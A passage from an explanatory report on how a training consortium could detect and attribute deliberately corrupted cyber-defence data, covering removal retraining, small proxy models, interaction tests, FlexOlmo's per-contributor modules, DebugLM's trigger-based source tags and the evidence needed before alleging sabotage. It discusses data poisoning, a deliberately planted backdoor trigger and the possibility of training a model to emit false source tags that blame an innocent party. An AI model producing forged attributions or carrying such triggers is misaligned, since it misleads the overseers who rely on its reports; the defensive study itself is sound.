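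The engineers could also retrain the full model without member A's data. That would take about as much compute as the original run and give only one result, which might be due to the seed. Testing every member this way would take seven such runs.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) combines several data experiments in one training run, which takes less compute than a separate run for each. Even after 70% of training, the experimental model's loss followed almost the same pattern as the original model's. A consortium could test suspicions about separate subjects this way, provided the changes did not affect each other.

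### Do small models rank data as large ones do?

The proxy test assumes that data which harms a small model also harms a large one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested a related assumption, that if one collection of text produces a better small model than another, it also produces a better large one. They trained 1,050 models, covering 25 collections and 14 model sizes with three random seeds each. In about 80% of comparisons between two collections, the one that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion.

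The result depended heavily on the test. Small models did so badly on two programming benchmarks that their accuracy was almost useless for choosing data. When the researchers instead measured the probability the models gave to correct answers, about 80% of the predictions were right. Predictions for two mathematics benchmarks stayed close to chance even with this measure. Investigating an intrusion, like solving mathematics problems, takes many steps of reasoning, so a small proxy might fail to show the damage there too.

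In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) obtained better results when they changed only the proportions of 24 subjects in one web collection. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 when the mixtures rank in the same order on small and large models and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. It was above 0.89 for small models with at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 for those with 1 million.

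The learning rate can reverse a ranking. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight increase changed which of two versions of the same web collection looked better. They explain this with the effect of one training step on the loss for test text:

change in loss ≈ −η(g_test · g) + (η²/2)gᵀHg

Here g and g_test are the gradients of the loss on the training data and the test text, and H is the curvature of the test loss. When the learning rate η is tiny, the first term dominates, and it measures how well the training data suits the test. At a higher learning rate, the second term can outweigh the first and change how the datasets rank.

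Across 23 datasets, the rank correlation between proxies and larger models was below 0.75 at ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 at much lower ones. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Wang and colleagues tuned the large model separately for each dataset, which makes the ranking harder to predict. An investigation concerns a finished run whose settings are known, so it may be closer to Chen and colleagues' easier case. The engineers should still run their proxies at more than one learning rate. If member A's reports look harmful at one rate and helpful at another, the test is inconclusive.

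None of these studies used target models larger than about 1 billion parameters. Proxies may also indicate the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. In the filtering experiments, removing a subject from the training data hurt larger models more. Finding no harm in a proxy therefore does not rule out harm to the target model.

### When two contributions overlap or interact

Replacing one member's data can give the wrong answer when two members are responsible for the damage. If A and B supply the same false reports, as in the Shapley example, replacing only A's data or only B's will not raise the score, so both will look innocent.

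Contributions that are each correct can also damage a model when combined. Suppose A and B both number the common types of attack, but use the same numbers for different types. A model trained on both archives confuses the types. Replacing either archive fixes the problem, so each member looks fully responsible.

The engineers can distinguish these cases by training all four combinations:

| Original reports in the training data | Score if A and B share false reports | Score if their numbering clashes |
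|---|---|---|
| Neither A's nor B's | 70% | 70% |
| A's only | 62% | 70% |
| B's only | 62% | 70% |
| Both | 62% | 62% |

They can then calculate the interaction:

interaction = both − A only − B only + neither

The interaction is +8 points for the shared false reports and −8 for the clashing numbers. It would be zero if the two members' effects added up. Measuring an interaction takes about twice as many runs of each version as comparing two versions does at the same precision.

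Seven members form 21 pairs, so testing every pair would be expensive. Chen and colleagues measure "coupling", meaning how strongly two data sources affect the same benchmarks. A consortium could start by testing pairs that are strongly coupled on cyber defence benchmarks.

Removing data can also have effects unrelated to its quality. *Natural Ungrokking* found that filtering a corpus can make a small model lose a rare rule without removing any examples of it. So if a score changes after the engineers remove some documents, they cannot assume that those documents taught the ability it measures. Replacing an equal amount of randomly chosen text from the same member would provide a useful comparison.

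### FlexOlmo: a separate module for each contributor

A consortium can avoid much of this retraining by keeping contributions separate inside the model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) does this with a mixture-of-experts design, in which parts of the model are divided into modules called experts and a router chooses which experts process each token.

The researchers first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner then took a copy and trained one new module on its own data, leaving the public parts unchanged. Because every new module was trained to work with the same public module, the researchers could combine them without training on all the data together. The largest version had eight modules and 37 billion parameters, and used 20 billion of those parameters for each token.

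Engineers remove a contribution by switching off its module. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. A consortium with seven contributors could test all 128 combinations of modules by running benchmarks, without retraining. That would make it practical to calculate Shapley values and find overlaps like the one between A and B.

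The table shows results for a smaller version with public text and three other sources: mathematics, code and educational text. The joint models trained on all the data together.

| Model | Average score | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, same computing power, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, twice the computing power, same data | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

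FlexOlmo did slightly better on average than joint training with the same computing power, but worse at code, which would be a serious drawback for a model meant to help with cyber defence. Running a version with three active modules also took 2.5 times as much computing power per token as running an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters.

The design lets members train on their data without sharing it, which might persuade a state to use records it would never hand over. But the other members then cannot read the data or check it for errors, and each member controls both what its module trains on and how it trains. Neither switching off modules nor attribution can reveal reports that a member withheld.

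The researchers designed their datasets not to overlap. Members of a real consortium would often hold copies of the same documents, so removing one member's module might leave the same errors in another's.

### DebugLM: teaching a model to name its sources

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, trained models to report which dataset an answer came from. The model processes each training example in two forms. One is an ordinary request and answer. In the other, a special debug marker comes before the request and a tag naming the dataset follows the answer. Training minimises the combined loss:

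L = L_standard + βL_debug

The number β sets how much weight the tagged examples receive. Training on them gives the model a harmless backdoor, so an engineer can later add the marker to a request and read the tag at the end of the answer.

The researchers tested two models with 8 billion parameters on five datasets that included medical advice, invented authors and questions about weapons. Both models named the right dataset about 96% of the time. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters, given only the finished answer, was right 98% to 99% of the time. But DebugLM did not need a second model, so it produced an answer and its source slightly faster.

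The tags' effect on general ability is uncertain. MMLU scores fell from 58.6% to 52.1% for the Llama model and from 70.1% to 68.7% for Qwen. But Mo and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals, not with models trained on the same data without tags, so some of the loss may have come from the additional training itself.

A tag is also weaker evidence than a removal test, because a model could learn to recognise a dataset's subject without tracing what caused its answer. Mo and colleagues argue that DebugLM's tags don't work this way, partly because they stayed accurate when answers were a single letter, while other methods often failed. But DebugLM could also use the question, while the other methods had only the letter.

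The five datasets covered different material, but two members' incident reports might be nearly indistinguishable. The researchers leave open whether the method works with very large numbers of overlapping sources. They also warn that somebody could train a model to produce false tags, which might lead people in a joint project to blame an innocent member. A consortium could use DebugLM to choose which contributions to test first, but it should confirm the result by retraining.

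### From cause to intent

Replacement tests can establish that member A's reports lowered the score, but not that A intended harm, because an honest mistake could have harmed the model just as much.

The partners should first confirm that the errors were present when A delivered the reports. A cleaning program, a translation tool or another member's staff could have introduced them later. If the consortium recorded each file's digital fingerprint at delivery, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it, the partners could use it to tell whether the file had changed since then.

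Errors concentrated in strategic fields would be some evidence of sabotage. Suppose reviewers find mistakes in 2% of A's reports on office networks and 15% of those on power grids. If the same staff prepared both archives in the same way, carelessness would not easily explain the difference. But reports on power grids may be harder to write, and officials may have removed details for security. Comparing A's power grid reports with another country's would show whether such errors are common in the field.

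A more accurate version of the data kept at home would be stronger evidence, especially if it was older than the contribution. If A gave the consortium reports with the wrong cause of an intrusion while its own security agency used reports with the right one, somebody probably knew the contributed reports were wrong. A version that was only more complete would be much weaker evidence, because states have ordinary reasons to keep secrets. Partners would rarely see either kind of version unless A allowed an inspection or somebody leaked it.

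Altered source records may be the most useful evidence, because partners can sometimes check them without access to secret archives. They might find that a contributed report differs from a published original, or that somebody changed its date or author. A software fault usually affects every file it processes in the same way, so it is much harder to blame a fault for changes that reverse the conclusions of selected reports and leave the rest intact. Even if the changes were deliberate, an employee may have made them without the government's knowledge.

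### The cost of a false accusation

Partners can overestimate how much suspicious evidence proves. Suppose sabotage causes 1 in 100 unexplained drops in a score, and the partners find evidence that is 20 times as likely under sabotage as under honest error. The probability of sabotage is then only about 17%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to about 80%. But the two pieces may not be independent, since a single secrecy rule could explain both the errors in A's reports on power grids and the better version it kept at home.

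A false accusation could do more damage than the faulty reports. Member A might leave and take 40% of the cyber-defence text with it. Other members might stop sharing archives that only they hold, since errors in those archives would be easiest to blame on them. The real cause, perhaps a fault in the consortium's own software, would remain and could damage the next model. Suspicion can also last a long time, as it did about the elliptic-curve seeds.

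While intent remains uncertain, the partners can stop using the harmful reports and ask for corrected copies. They can privately give A the list of documents and the test results, and let its engineers repeat the experiment. If A says the originals are secret, an independent reviewer with the right clearance could compare them with the contributed versions at A's premises.
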